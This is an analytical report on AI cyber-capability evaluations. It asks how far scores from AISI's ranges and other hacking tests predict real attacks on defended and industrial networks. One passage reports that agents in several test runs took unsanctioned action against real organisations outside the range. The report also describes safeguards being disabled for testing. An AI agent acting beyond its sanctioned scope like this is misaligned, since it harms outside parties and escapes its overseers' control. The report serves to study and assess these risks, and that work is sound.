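# From easy cyber ranges to critical infrastructure: how far AI hacking tests predict real attacks

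## What cyber ranges test and how industrial networks differ from them

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing cyberattacks and defences. Most ranges are used to train people, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds them to find out how much of a cyberattack an AI system can carry out by itself. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to take over one of AISI's simulated companies from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the attack.

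The simulated company was small and weakly defended, and nobody was monitoring its network. AISI concluded that the model could attack networks of that kind once somebody had got it inside, but could not say for sure how it would fare against well-defended ones. A power station's office network may resemble the simulated company's fairly closely. But the station also has computers behind the office network that open breakers and regulate turbines, and a test on a simulated company does not cover those.

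### Agents, puzzles and ranges

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, with no person approving each step. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent in a typical test receives a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it alone over many steps.

Every score depends on the model's token budget and on whether its safeguards are enabled. The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, a measure of computing effort. In April, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still getting further as it approached that limit, so a failure may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. AISI also often disables safeguards, the refusals and filters in a model's public version, to see the most the model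 can do. Scores from those tests are therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary subscriber could get the same model to do.

The older kind of test is the capture-the-flag challenge, a hacking puzzle in which a player connects to a vulnerable server and looks for a hidden string of text, the flag. A computer can easily mark the answer by comparing two strings. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025), a member of the institute's staff, described what these puzzles miss. Nearly all of them run on Linux servers, while company networks have many Windows machines. The puzzle's network is at most a few containers (lightweight simulated computers) that can all connect to one another, so the player has little to explore, and there are few false trails. Almost none of the puzzles has realistic monitoring. Ghanem also said that much of a real intrusion is "incredibly boring", so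 people who write puzzles for fun leave it out, but he thought the boring parts were probably where it matters most to measure how models compare with humans.

A cyber range includes the tedious work that puzzles with a single flag leave out. It has several machines on separate network segments, and what the agent learns in one place may only become useful in another, after some backtracking. AISI describes its ranges as networks that experts build around attack chains, which are the sequences of steps from first access to the attacker's goal. The Last Ones, the simulated company that Mythos Preview took over, has a chain of 32 steps. Because the steps have an order, testers can record how far a failed attempt got, which they can't do with a single-flag puzzle.

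The person who designs a cyber range usually knows a way through it. A working company's network isn't designed to have a way through, though it may still have one. Adding more machines to a range does not remove this difference.

### What makes a range easy

An easy range is a range with known weaknesses, a route left in on purpose, and nobody watching or responding. AISI's first two ranges, The Last Ones and an industrial one called Cooling Tower, fit that description. Seven features do most of the work:

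- Old flaws. The machines run software with weaknesses that a careful owner would have patched.
- A planted route, meaning a path to the goal that the builders deliberately left open. Persistence always has something to find.
- No monitoring. An active defender is a person or program that watches for intruders during an attack and acts against them, and an easy range has none.
- No penalty for noise. An action that would set off an alarm in a real company costs the agent nothing.
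- Small size. There is less to search and less to get lost in.
- No real users. Nobody logs in, changes a setting or reports that something looks odd.
- Access given at the start. The agent begins with a foothold: access to one machine or segment inside the network, from which an attacker can go further.

Ghanem defended the last of these. He said there are many ways to get initial access, and AISI wanted to know what a model could do afterwards. That is a reasonable use of limited testing time, but it means a range score doesn't measure whether a model can get initial access.

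Not every feature on the list favours the attacker, so making a range more realistic does not necessarily lower the score. Users might notice an intruder, but they also choose bad passwords and open attachments. A small, freshly built network lacks the forgotten servers and leftover accounts that pile up in an old company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the absence of real users and of "legacy clutter" among the ways in which even AISI's hardest range differs from most organisations.

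### How AISI's ranges changed

AISI has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. It often had only a short time with a new model before release, so it wanted tests that a computer could mark. It started by commissioning its own capture-the-flag puzzles, then adapted public ones. Hundreds of players had already tried the public puzzles, which gave AISI a free human baseline, but the solutions were often online and might have been in a model's training data.

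By February 2025 the institute was putting most of this effort into ranges. It had looked at the ranges for sale and found few that suited its needs. The biggest market was for training people. *The FBI built a fake town to train agents for cyberattacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes an elaborate recent example, a 22,000-square-foot replica town in Huntsville, Alabama, with a hospital, a power company and about 200 servers. Ghanem complained that training ranges tend to demonstrate one weakness at a time and do little to confuse the player. He also said one reason good ranges are scarce is that the people able to build them are busy defending real networks, which he thought was probably as it should be.

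So AISI built its own, running many virtual machines on large physical servers. This let it mix operating systems, divide the network properly and, for industrial ranges, imitate the controllers that drive machinery. Ghanem already wanted the ranges to include realistic defensive tools. More than a year later, the two ranges whose results AISI published still lacked them, and in May 2026 AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* again listed active defences among the planned additions.

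A different design problem arose in July, when AISI compared an existing range with a new one over 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could fetch tools, and in 10 of the runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations outside the range. AISI found no resulting harm. Some of the runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI responded by tightening network controls, monitoring tests live and adding checks that each task can be solved by its intended route.

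A range without an intended route followed in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a simulated research company whose network is meant to be hardened, which means patched, tightly configured and divided into separate parts, whether or not anyone is monitoring it. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Two OpenAI models, tested with safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run. Zero Energy's machines have automatic protection, but there is still no person or AI responding to intruders. It is also an office network that controls no machinery.

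### An industrial site in layers

Engineers divide the computers of an industrial site into two worlds. Information technology (IT) is the office side: mail, files, accounts and business software. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment. An industrial control system (ICS) is the OT hardware and software that controls a particular process, such as water treatment. The standard American reference is the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, revised in September 2023. It recommends that owners arrange a site in layers. Simplified, they look like this:

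| Layer | What is in it |
|---|---|
| Office network | Ordinary IT, with a connection to the outside world |
| Boundary zone | Servers and firewalls between office and plant, also known as a demilitarised zone or DMZ |
| Control room | Operators' screens, control servers, engineers' workstations and a store of past readings |
| Controllers | Programmable logic controllers and similar devices |
| Physical process | The water, steam or current itself, with the sensors, valves and motors attached to it |
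| Safety system | Separate sensors, logic and shut-off equipment, found where a failure could be dangerous |

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and controls valves, pumps or switches in a repeating loop. In a waterworks, for example, a sensor measures the water level in a tank, and the PLC compares the reading with a target and opens or closes a valve to move the level toward it. Such loops repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes, mostly with no person involved. Operators watch from the control room and set or change the targets.

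NIST advises owners to allow traffic only between neighbouring network layers, so that an office computer can never reach a controller directly, and to give staff separate accounts for office and plant. Some sites also install a gateway that physically lets data flow in only one direction. A separate safety system is designed to bring the process to a safe state when readings cross a set threshold, even if the ordinary control system has failed. Traditionally, the safety system had no connection to the rest of the plant, though some newer designs let the two communicate.

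This is how a site should be laid out, but real sites separate the parts of their networks less clearly. In a pipeline or power grid, the controllers are spread over hundreds of miles and connected by radio, phone line or satellite. NIST notes that OT has lost much of its isolation as owners have adopted standard computers and connected plants to business systems.

The priorities also differ. An office mainly needs to keep its data from being stolen or altered, and can tolerate an hour's downtime. In a plant, according to NIST, safety comes first, and integrity and availability usually matter more than confidentiality. Someone who copies a waterworks' pump readings does limited harm, but if the pumps stop, the town loses its water, and if operators can't monitor a hot or pressurised process, people may die. Many processes run continuously, so operators often can't restart a misbehaving computer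 as an office would. A screen that locks after three wrong passwords, a sensible security measure elsewhere, can be unacceptable in a control room because an operator may need it in an emergency.

Plants are slow to patch because of the same priorities. An office can install most updates automatically, but in a plant both the vendor and the owner have to test an update thoroughly first, because a fault in it could disturb the process. The owner then has to plan a shutdown days or weeks ahead, and sometimes the system needs formal approval again. NIST puts the life of OT equipment at 10 to 15 years or more, against three to five for office computers, so some of it runs on operating systems that no longer receive patches. Old flaws are therefore fairly normal in a plant, though they look like a concession to the attacker in a simulated office. The plant relies largely on the layers of defense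 in front of those flaws.

### Four inferences in one

Concluding that an AI agent could black out a city because one took over a simulated company requires four separate inferences. Any one of them can be wrong even if the others are right, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all four.

Moving from easy networks to hardened ones increases the difficulty. An agent that does well on a network where the builders planted an attack route may find nothing on one where they didn't. Zero Energy tests this step directly, so its result is important.

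Whether results from unmonitored networks carry over to monitored ones is a separate question, which Zero Energy barely tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run there took 15.4 hours, according to Zorz. In the range, those hours cost only money. At a company with a competent security team, somebody might notice the intruder in that time and cut it off, so hardening may be worth more on a monitored network than it appears to be in an unmonitored test. Unusual traffic is easier to spot in a plant than in an office because plant traffic is far more repetitive. But NIST warns plant owners to think hard before letting software block suspicious traffic automatically, because the block itself might disrupt the industrial process.

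Whether skill in IT carries over to OT depends on what the agent knows about industrial equipment, and test results on this are easy to misread. When Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April, AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the IT part of the range, so the failure was almost no evidence about its ability with industrial equipment. A newer version of the model finished the range the following month, but the network wasn't hardened or monitored.

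An intruder who can send commands to a controller may still be unable to cause physical damage, because they may not know what those commands will do to a boiler or a grid. NIST observes that even the people who run such systems often need a control specialist and an expert in the physical process to work out the effects together. The safety system may also shut the process down before any damage occurs, and operators at some sites can run the equipment by hand. Even without physical damage, a shutdown does serious harm if the plant supplies a city with power.

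## The weakly defended office ranges and what AI agents did on them

Most of the range scores AISI has published come from one simulated company, The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines on four subnetworks, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data, the goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. The agent starts inside the network with a standard set of security-testing tools, and has to explore the network, steal login details and move from machine to machine to reach the database. When the record of an attempt gets too long for the model to read at once, software condenses it so the attempt can continue.

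### Scores from April to July 2026

In April, with 100 million tokens per attempt, Claude Mythos Preview finished the chain in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it finished in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI reported 3 of 10 in May.

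By May, AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It had the same name as the April version, and AISI remarked that large jumps in ability can occur without a new release. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Anthropic's partners also received the newer version.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports newer scores. By July, four publicly released models with private weights had finished The Last Ones. The best two, which the assessment does not name, finished it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished it in 1 of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps.

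### What the average step count hides

Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps over ten attempts in April, but three attempts that completed all 32 raised that average. The other seven must have averaged about 18, barely more than Opus 4.6's average of about 16. Most of the six-step gap between the two models therefore comes from the three complete attempts.

The averages can also make two models look more alike than they are. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, but only one of them finished an attack. The best model averaged 28.5 steps, or 89% of the chain, but failed to finish in 3 of its 10 attempts.

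The steps aren't equally difficult either. AISI groups them into nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of the network, and a model can move quickly through several steps and then spend the rest of its budget on one. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, and then stalled. AISI cautioned that the curve alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long attack going.

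A stalled attempt could still harm a real company, since the intruder might already have stolen passwords. Knowing how many attempts passed each milestone would help in judging that kind of damage.

### Why more tokens help

Until late 2025, a bigger token budget rarely improved a model's score. Models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed. AISI and the security company Irregular ran models from before and during November 2025 on private hacking tasks, with budgets of 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular, much larger than usual. All the models gained, but the newer ones gained more and could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose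 from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

This is probably because breaking into a network is largely a search. Most of what an agent tries will fail, but each failure rules something out. A model can use its tokens to make progress if it keeps track of what has failed, but otherwise it will repeat the same attempts.

On AISI's tasks, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain took more tokens. On that pattern, going from 50 million tokens to 100 million helps about as much as going from 10 million to 20 million, but takes 50 million extra tokens instead of 10 million. A model that fails at 100 million tokens might therefore need several times as many to succeed. AISI also warned that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

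Even the large budgets are fairly cheap. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt on a range costs about $85 with Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, which would bring an attempt to about $425. Irregular prefers to measure cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $425 per attempt, a completed attack on The Last Ones would cost around $1,400 if 3 in 10 attempts succeed and around $700 if 6 in 10 do. These rough estimates assume that every attempt uses its whole budget, but both are probably less than a security consultant would charge for 20 hours.

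### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are few. Suppose a model has a fixed probability *p* of finishing any one attempt, and that the attempts don't affect one another. The probability of exactly *k* completions in ten is then

C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of ten. If *p* were about 7%, a model would score 3 or more only about once in 40 sets of ten attempts. If *p* were about 65%, it would score 3 or fewer equally rarely. The rates between those two limits form the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates with which a score of 3 out of 10 is reasonably compatible. The same calculation for the other scores gives these intervals:

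| Completions in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true rate | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% | Kimi K3 |
| 3 | 7% to 65% | Mythos Preview in April; GPT-5.5 in May |
| 6 | 26% to 88% | Newer version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 | 35% to 93% | Best score by July |

The intervals overlap a good deal, so small differences between models mean little. GPT-5.5's two scores, 2 and 3 out of 10, are practically the same. Even the rise from 3 to 6 between the two versions of Mythos Preview is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If both versions were equally good and finished nine of their twenty attempts between them, chance alone would give the newer one a lead at least this large about 18% of the time. Stronger evidence is that the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, which no model had done before. The difference between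 0 and 7 completions is much harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a split that lopsided only about once in 650 times.

A score of zero is also only limited reassurance. A model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of 20% or 30%. The average step count is useful here, despite its faults, because every failed attempt adds some information. Opus 4.6 typically stopped halfway, which makes a high true success rate less likely.

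A modest success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one completion in five attempts is 83%. The per-attempt rate is uncertain, though. At 7%, the chance over five attempts is only about 30%, and at 65% it is over 99%. These figures also hold only if no failed attempt alerts anyone.

All these intervals measure chance variation between attempts on one network. A thousand more attempts on The Last Ones would make them very narrow, but it would take tests on more networks to show how the same model would do at a company with different software and a different layout.

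### Eight more office networks

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight such ranges at Fudan University in China for *AGENTCYBERRANGE*. The ranges hold 156 internal machines, with 15 to 23 in each, on several separate networks. Only 43 lie on an attack chain. The other 113 are decoys meant to waste the agent's time, as the many uninteresting machines in a real company would. Access is also harder, because the agent receives only the address of an entry point and has to break into the first machine itself.

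The team tested six agents, each a model paired with software for running it, and gave them three attempts per range. An attempt ended after 500 steps or two hours. Automatic checks recorded which machines the agent had taken over. GPT-5.5 came first with an average success rate of 31.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 was second with 15%, not counting 12 attempts in which it refused to continue on safety grounds. The weakest agent, which ran an older Kimi model, succeeded less than 6% of the time.

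GPT-5.5's 31.7% is close to its 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones only by coincidence. The Last Ones figure counts complete attacks, while Liu and colleagues gave credit for individual machines, so an agent could earn a respectable score without finishing a range. The wide variation between ranges is more informative. The best agents took over nearly everything on some ranges and got no further than the entry point on others. The same agent's results also varied noticeably between attempts on the same range.

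Liu and colleagues examined why agents failed and found that they spent many steps on machines with no usable weakness. After taking over a machine, agents also often neglected to search it for information that would help them go further. When the team told agents about specific weaknesses in the network, GPT-5.5's success rate rose to 46.3%, so finding the weaknesses was part of the difficulty. But it still failed at more than half of the tasks, which suggests that combining the weaknesses into a complete attack was also hard.

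These scores probably understate what the models could do, because the two-hour limit is tight and several of the agents used most of it on average. In other ways the ranges are less realistic than The Last Ones. They consist of containers and leave out attacks on the Windows systems that manage accounts in many companies, which are two of the faults Ghanem found in hacking puzzles. A few of the ranges include antivirus software or a simulated defender, so the overall figure mixes easy ranges with somewhat harder ones.

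### How much the operator needs to know

AISI's staff know how to set up an agent for a cyberattack. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have some evidence on whether an amateur could get similar results. They had earlier given hacking puzzles to novices and to people with technical backgrounds, some of them in security. The participants had up to eight hours and could use the best chatbots of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder puzzles, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference.

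Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then tried the same puzzles with Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer. Using Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet, they solved every puzzle in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. Their instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only to deal with hung processes.

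The second round had no novices. The researchers typed the instructions themselves and inferred that a novice could have done the same. The instructions were simple enough to make that plausible, though some beginners would struggle to install the program or to notice that it had hung. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the 2026 models were newer and could act for themselves, while the chatbots could only advise. In one case a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so not every puzzle was fresh. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about systems that owners have only half repaired after a break-in.

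Puzzles are easier than ranges. Opus 4.6 stopped halfway through The Last Ones on average and never finished it. RAND's result therefore supports only the claim that an agent can supply much of the technical skill an amateur lacks when the target is a single machine with a known kind of weakness. It doesn't show that an amateur could have taken over a simulated company with the same tools.

### Models that anyone can download

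The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer loses those options once it is released, and users can often remove the refusals it learned in training. The time open models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare before an ability becomes available without safeguards.

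In July, AISI estimated that open models lagged by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, released in February. The 7-month figure comes from the ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models even when new. AISI gives the range comparison less weight because it has so few ranges. It also said it made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so their scores may be slightly low.

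AISI's estimate did not yet cover Kimi K3, and it left open whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the weights followed. Judged by one completed attack, the lag on The Last Ones had shrunk to about three months. Judged by average steps, Kimi K3 was level with Opus 4.6, which puts the lag at five months. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, fewer than Mythos Preview's three successes in April. The three-month estimate depends on a single attempt that chance could have decided, so five months is probably the better guide.

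Safeguards make the practical gap smaller than the gap in scores. UK AISI / CAISI had to disable the American models' safeguards for the tests, but Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so its score is close to what any user could expect. Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token attempt would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. But the largest models are hard to run privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer.

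### What AISI says its ranges lack

AISI says The Last Ones differs from a real company because it has no active defenders or defensive software, doesn't penalize agents for noise, and gives them access at the start. These are most of the features of an easy range. The joint assessment in July added the planted route to the list.

AISI expected these omissions to become a problem for measurement as well as realism, because ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. By July, scores on The Last Ones had reached 6 and 7 out of 10, already close to that point. In April the institute said it would build ranges with active monitoring, intruder-detection software on each machine, and responses to incidents in progress. Zero Energy implements only part of that plan.

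## Three readings of the range results

There is little dispute about what happened on the ranges. People disagree about what follows from it for a bank with a security team, or for a town's waterworks. Since April they have read the results in three ways:

- The narrow reading. A range score is evidence about networks like that range, and weak evidence about defended or industrial ones.
- The early-warning reading. A range score is the least that current models can do, and success against harder targets will follow within months.
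- The weak-target reading. The gap between range and reality matters less than it seems, because much real infrastructure is about as weak as an easy range.

AISI, the American consulting firm Booz Allen and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have each published statements that support more than one of the three readings.

### The narrow reading

AISI gave the narrow reading in the same post that announced Mythos Preview's success. It wrote that, because its ranges were undefended, "we cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. AISI was similarly cautious about its shorter hacking tasks, which cover only some of the abilities a real attack would need, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

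The missing defenders matter so much because most of what an agent tries will fail. On an unmonitored network a failure costs a few tokens, but on a monitored one it is also a chance for somebody to notice. Suppose each suspicious action has a probability *d* of provoking a response that ends the attack, and the attack takes *n* such actions. The chance of getting through all of them is

(1 − *d*)^*n*

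An agent that would always succeed if unmonitored succeeds only about 5% of the time if it takes 300 suspicious actions and each has a 1% chance of triggering a response. If that chance is 0.1%, it succeeds 74% of the time. The formula is crude, since it treats the actions as independent and assumes that the agent takes no extra care on a monitored network. But it shows that an agent with a high score on an unmonitored range could get almost any score on a monitored one.

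The NCSC's annual report predicts that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Defenders run the network, so they can put sensors on it, change it and decide what counts as normal behaviour there. The agency added that defenders will get this advantage only if they invest in it.

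Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, was gloomier in September. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon argued defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's software can usually detect whether an attack has worked, but defensive work often gives no such signal, and a mistaken automatic response can shut down the systems it should protect. He concluded that organisations can't yet rely on AI agents to defend them.

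Booz Allen argues that defenders still have time. Its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which ranks 18 models by hacking ability, concludes that real-world capability "still trails benchmark performance". The evidence for this is narrow. Nearly every model did well on a flaw that the firm had planted in a small program, while only Anthropic's best models spotted a genuine flaw in a large software library. The same paragraph of the report also says that all nine leading models scored zero on the genuine flaw, and The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that Booz Allen never reconciles the two statements. The comparison is a good reason to distrust scores on planted flaws, but it doesn't measure how much defenders slow an agent down. Booz Allen doesn't think defenders have long, though, because it expects most of the models to match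 the leader within six months.

The narrow reading looks strongest for industrial targets, because most of the published tests took place on office networks. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026), who runs the industrial network security company Dragos, writes that attention to AI's effect on industrial sites "lags far behind" attention to office IT. If he is right, nobody should be very confident about power stations in either direction. But he also writes that attackers are already operating inside industrial environments, which fits the weak-target reading better. There is also early direct evidence that industrial equipment is not simply beyond AI agents. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that agents met every objective across eight scenarios in Booz Allen's industrial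 laboratory.

AISI said in April that it didn't know how the model would do against defenders, because it hadn't tested that. Readers could easily mistake this for reassurance, but the claim that agents would fail against defenders is much stronger. It requires that the obstacles missing from the test would stop an agent rather than merely slow it down, and that real targets have those obstacles.

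Zero Energy has since weakened the stronger claim. Two models broke into a hardened network with no planted route, so anyone who still expects agents to fail has to rely on the remaining differences, chiefly monitoring, size and industrial equipment. That is reasonable if the differences are real, and some are. For instance, most organisations now depend on cloud services, and Zorz notes that Zero Energy has none. But someone who moves on to the next difference after every result can never be proved wrong. It would be fairer to name in advance a result that would settle the matter, such as repeated success against a competent security team that responds during the attack.

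### The early-warning reading

The April post also supports the early-warning reading. AISI wrote that Mythos Preview's success showed the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks from the inside. AISI expected the model to do better with more tokens.

Every test limits effort somehow, and AISI caps its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on its ranges, to keep results comparable between models. It uses those tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that without the cap, success rates would be too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon reliably. The longest task takes 12 hours, according to ITPro, and that is too short to find the point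 where the best models start to fail.

A test may also give the model less help than an attacker would. Booz Allen first ran its 18 models without supporting software, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th. When Booz Allen then gave Sonnet 5 a program that connects a model to tools and keeps it on task, Sonnet 5 rivalled the winner. Booz Allen concluded that testing models alone "materially understates the risk". AISI's agents worked on Zero Energy without human help, and Zorz reports that AISI thinks a person steering them could have improved the results.

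Models' progress on these tests has also repeatedly been surprising. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. The best result on Cooling Tower rose from no completions in April to 3 in 10 attempts, which AISI reported in May. Models then solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. In a post that Constantin quotes, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

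AISI's estimates agree with those of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI performance on software engineering. Help Net Security reports that METR estimates ability has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate it grows roughly sevenfold in a year, so an opinion based on last year's models is out of date.

A range score sets a floor for attacks on networks like the range, but it may not set one for attacks on a real company. Limits on tokens and support make the score too low for a real company, while planted attack routes and the absence of defenders make it too high. The score is a floor only if the first effect is larger. Testers' mistakes can also raise a score. On Zero Energy, a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

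The surprises have also been about test scores rather than actual attacks. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." By early November software makers were fixing flaws at a remarkable rate, but according to Martin, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. It is too early to call the warning wrong, but these five months show that attacks don't automatically rise when test scores do.

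Booz Allen calls good benchmarks an "early-warning system", but the success rate on Zero Energy alone gave no warning. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and the two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. Earlier results on The Last Ones gave a little more warning. About seven months passed between AISI's report that a model had finished The Last Ones and its November test of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and AISI saw "a rapid advance in cyber capability" during that period.

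Seven months is short compared with the decade or more that a plant may keep its equipment, so an owner who buys a controller now should plan for attackers far more capable than today's best model. This is perhaps the best practical argument for the early-warning reading, and it holds whether or not current models could attack a power station.

This reading depends on the trend continuing past obstacles that ranges have so far left out. Hardening makes the search for a route longer and more difficult, and models have been getting better at long searches. Defenders, by contrast, can change the network while the agent is working, and attacking physical equipment may take knowledge that isn't on any computer in the plant. Past progress on ranges is good evidence about how models will handle longer searches, but weaker evidence about how they will handle defenders or physical equipment.

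### The weak-target reading

The NCSC is the most prominent source of the weak-target reading. In a speech prepared for the November launch of the annual report, its chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long". He argued that AI lets attackers find and exploit old weaknesses on a far greater scale, rather than giving them new ways to attack. He criticised decades of "doing tech on the cheap", such as delaying upgrades and keeping systems in use after their support ends. According to Martin, the report adds that even hackers with links to governments often get in because owners haven't installed available patches in time.

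If Horne is right, the old flaws on easy ranges are fairly realistic, and a standard criticism of those ranges is much weaker.

Leiserson (2026), in *AI-Powered Cyber Threats Further Exposing Society's Fragile Foundations*, makes the same argument about infrastructure. He writes that water, energy and hospital systems rest on "fragile foundations", and that attackers are gaining access now for use later. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that criminals want easy money, so real attacks are "significantly simpler" than most hacking puzzles. His best guess is that attackers don't need to ask an AI for new flaws, because ones several years old still work well enough. On that view, it hardly matters whether an agent can defeat a hardened network, because most criminals would pick another victim.

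Some recent events are consistent with this reading. Over the summer, models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations, and Martin reports that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. In August, American agencies warned that attackers were using AI against exposed industrial controllers (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, 2026). The British government tested AI on its own live networks and found hundreds of potential security problems, some critical.

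Several of these sources have something to sell or to ask for. Leiserson's article appeared on a site run by Claroty, an industrial security vendor. The Next Web notes that Booz Allen published its ranking alongside a new defence product, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* calls for urgent investment. They may well be right, but surveys of actual sites would be better evidence than general statements about weakness. Sites also differ a good deal. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) covers two simulated attacks by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, in which the two target organisations fared differently.

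A network can also have many flaws but no route to anything important. In a real waterworks, the office network may be badly secured while the controllers sit behind a boundary that none of its flaws would let an attacker cross. So even if real networks have as many flaws as The Last Ones, an agent could succeed less often on them than on the range.

The hardest question for the weak-target reading is why attackers haven't already done more damage, if infrastructure has been weak for decades. One answer is that skilled attackers are scarce, in which case AI could change a great deal because it makes skill easier to get. Another is that few people want to shut down a waterworks, or that those who could fear retaliation or see no money in it. AI would then change much less. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) leans towards the first answer. It predicts that AI will leave attackers'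 goals largely unchanged but let them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. Sanabria hasn't seen a rise in the use of previously unknown flaws, but he expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack for them.

It also matters whether the attacker needs a particular target. A criminal who will take any victim can search for the weakest site in the country, so the average level of defence hardly matters to them. A government that wants to disable one particular grid has to get past that grid's defences. The weakest sites may be small ones whose failure would affect few people, though an attacker with cheap agents could attack many of them at once.

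### Where the readings are compatible

A simple sum shows how far all three readings can be true together. Let *w* be the share of networks that are about as weak as an easy range, *s* an agent's success rate on those, and *h* its success rate on better-defended networks. Over all networks, its success rate is

*w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *h*

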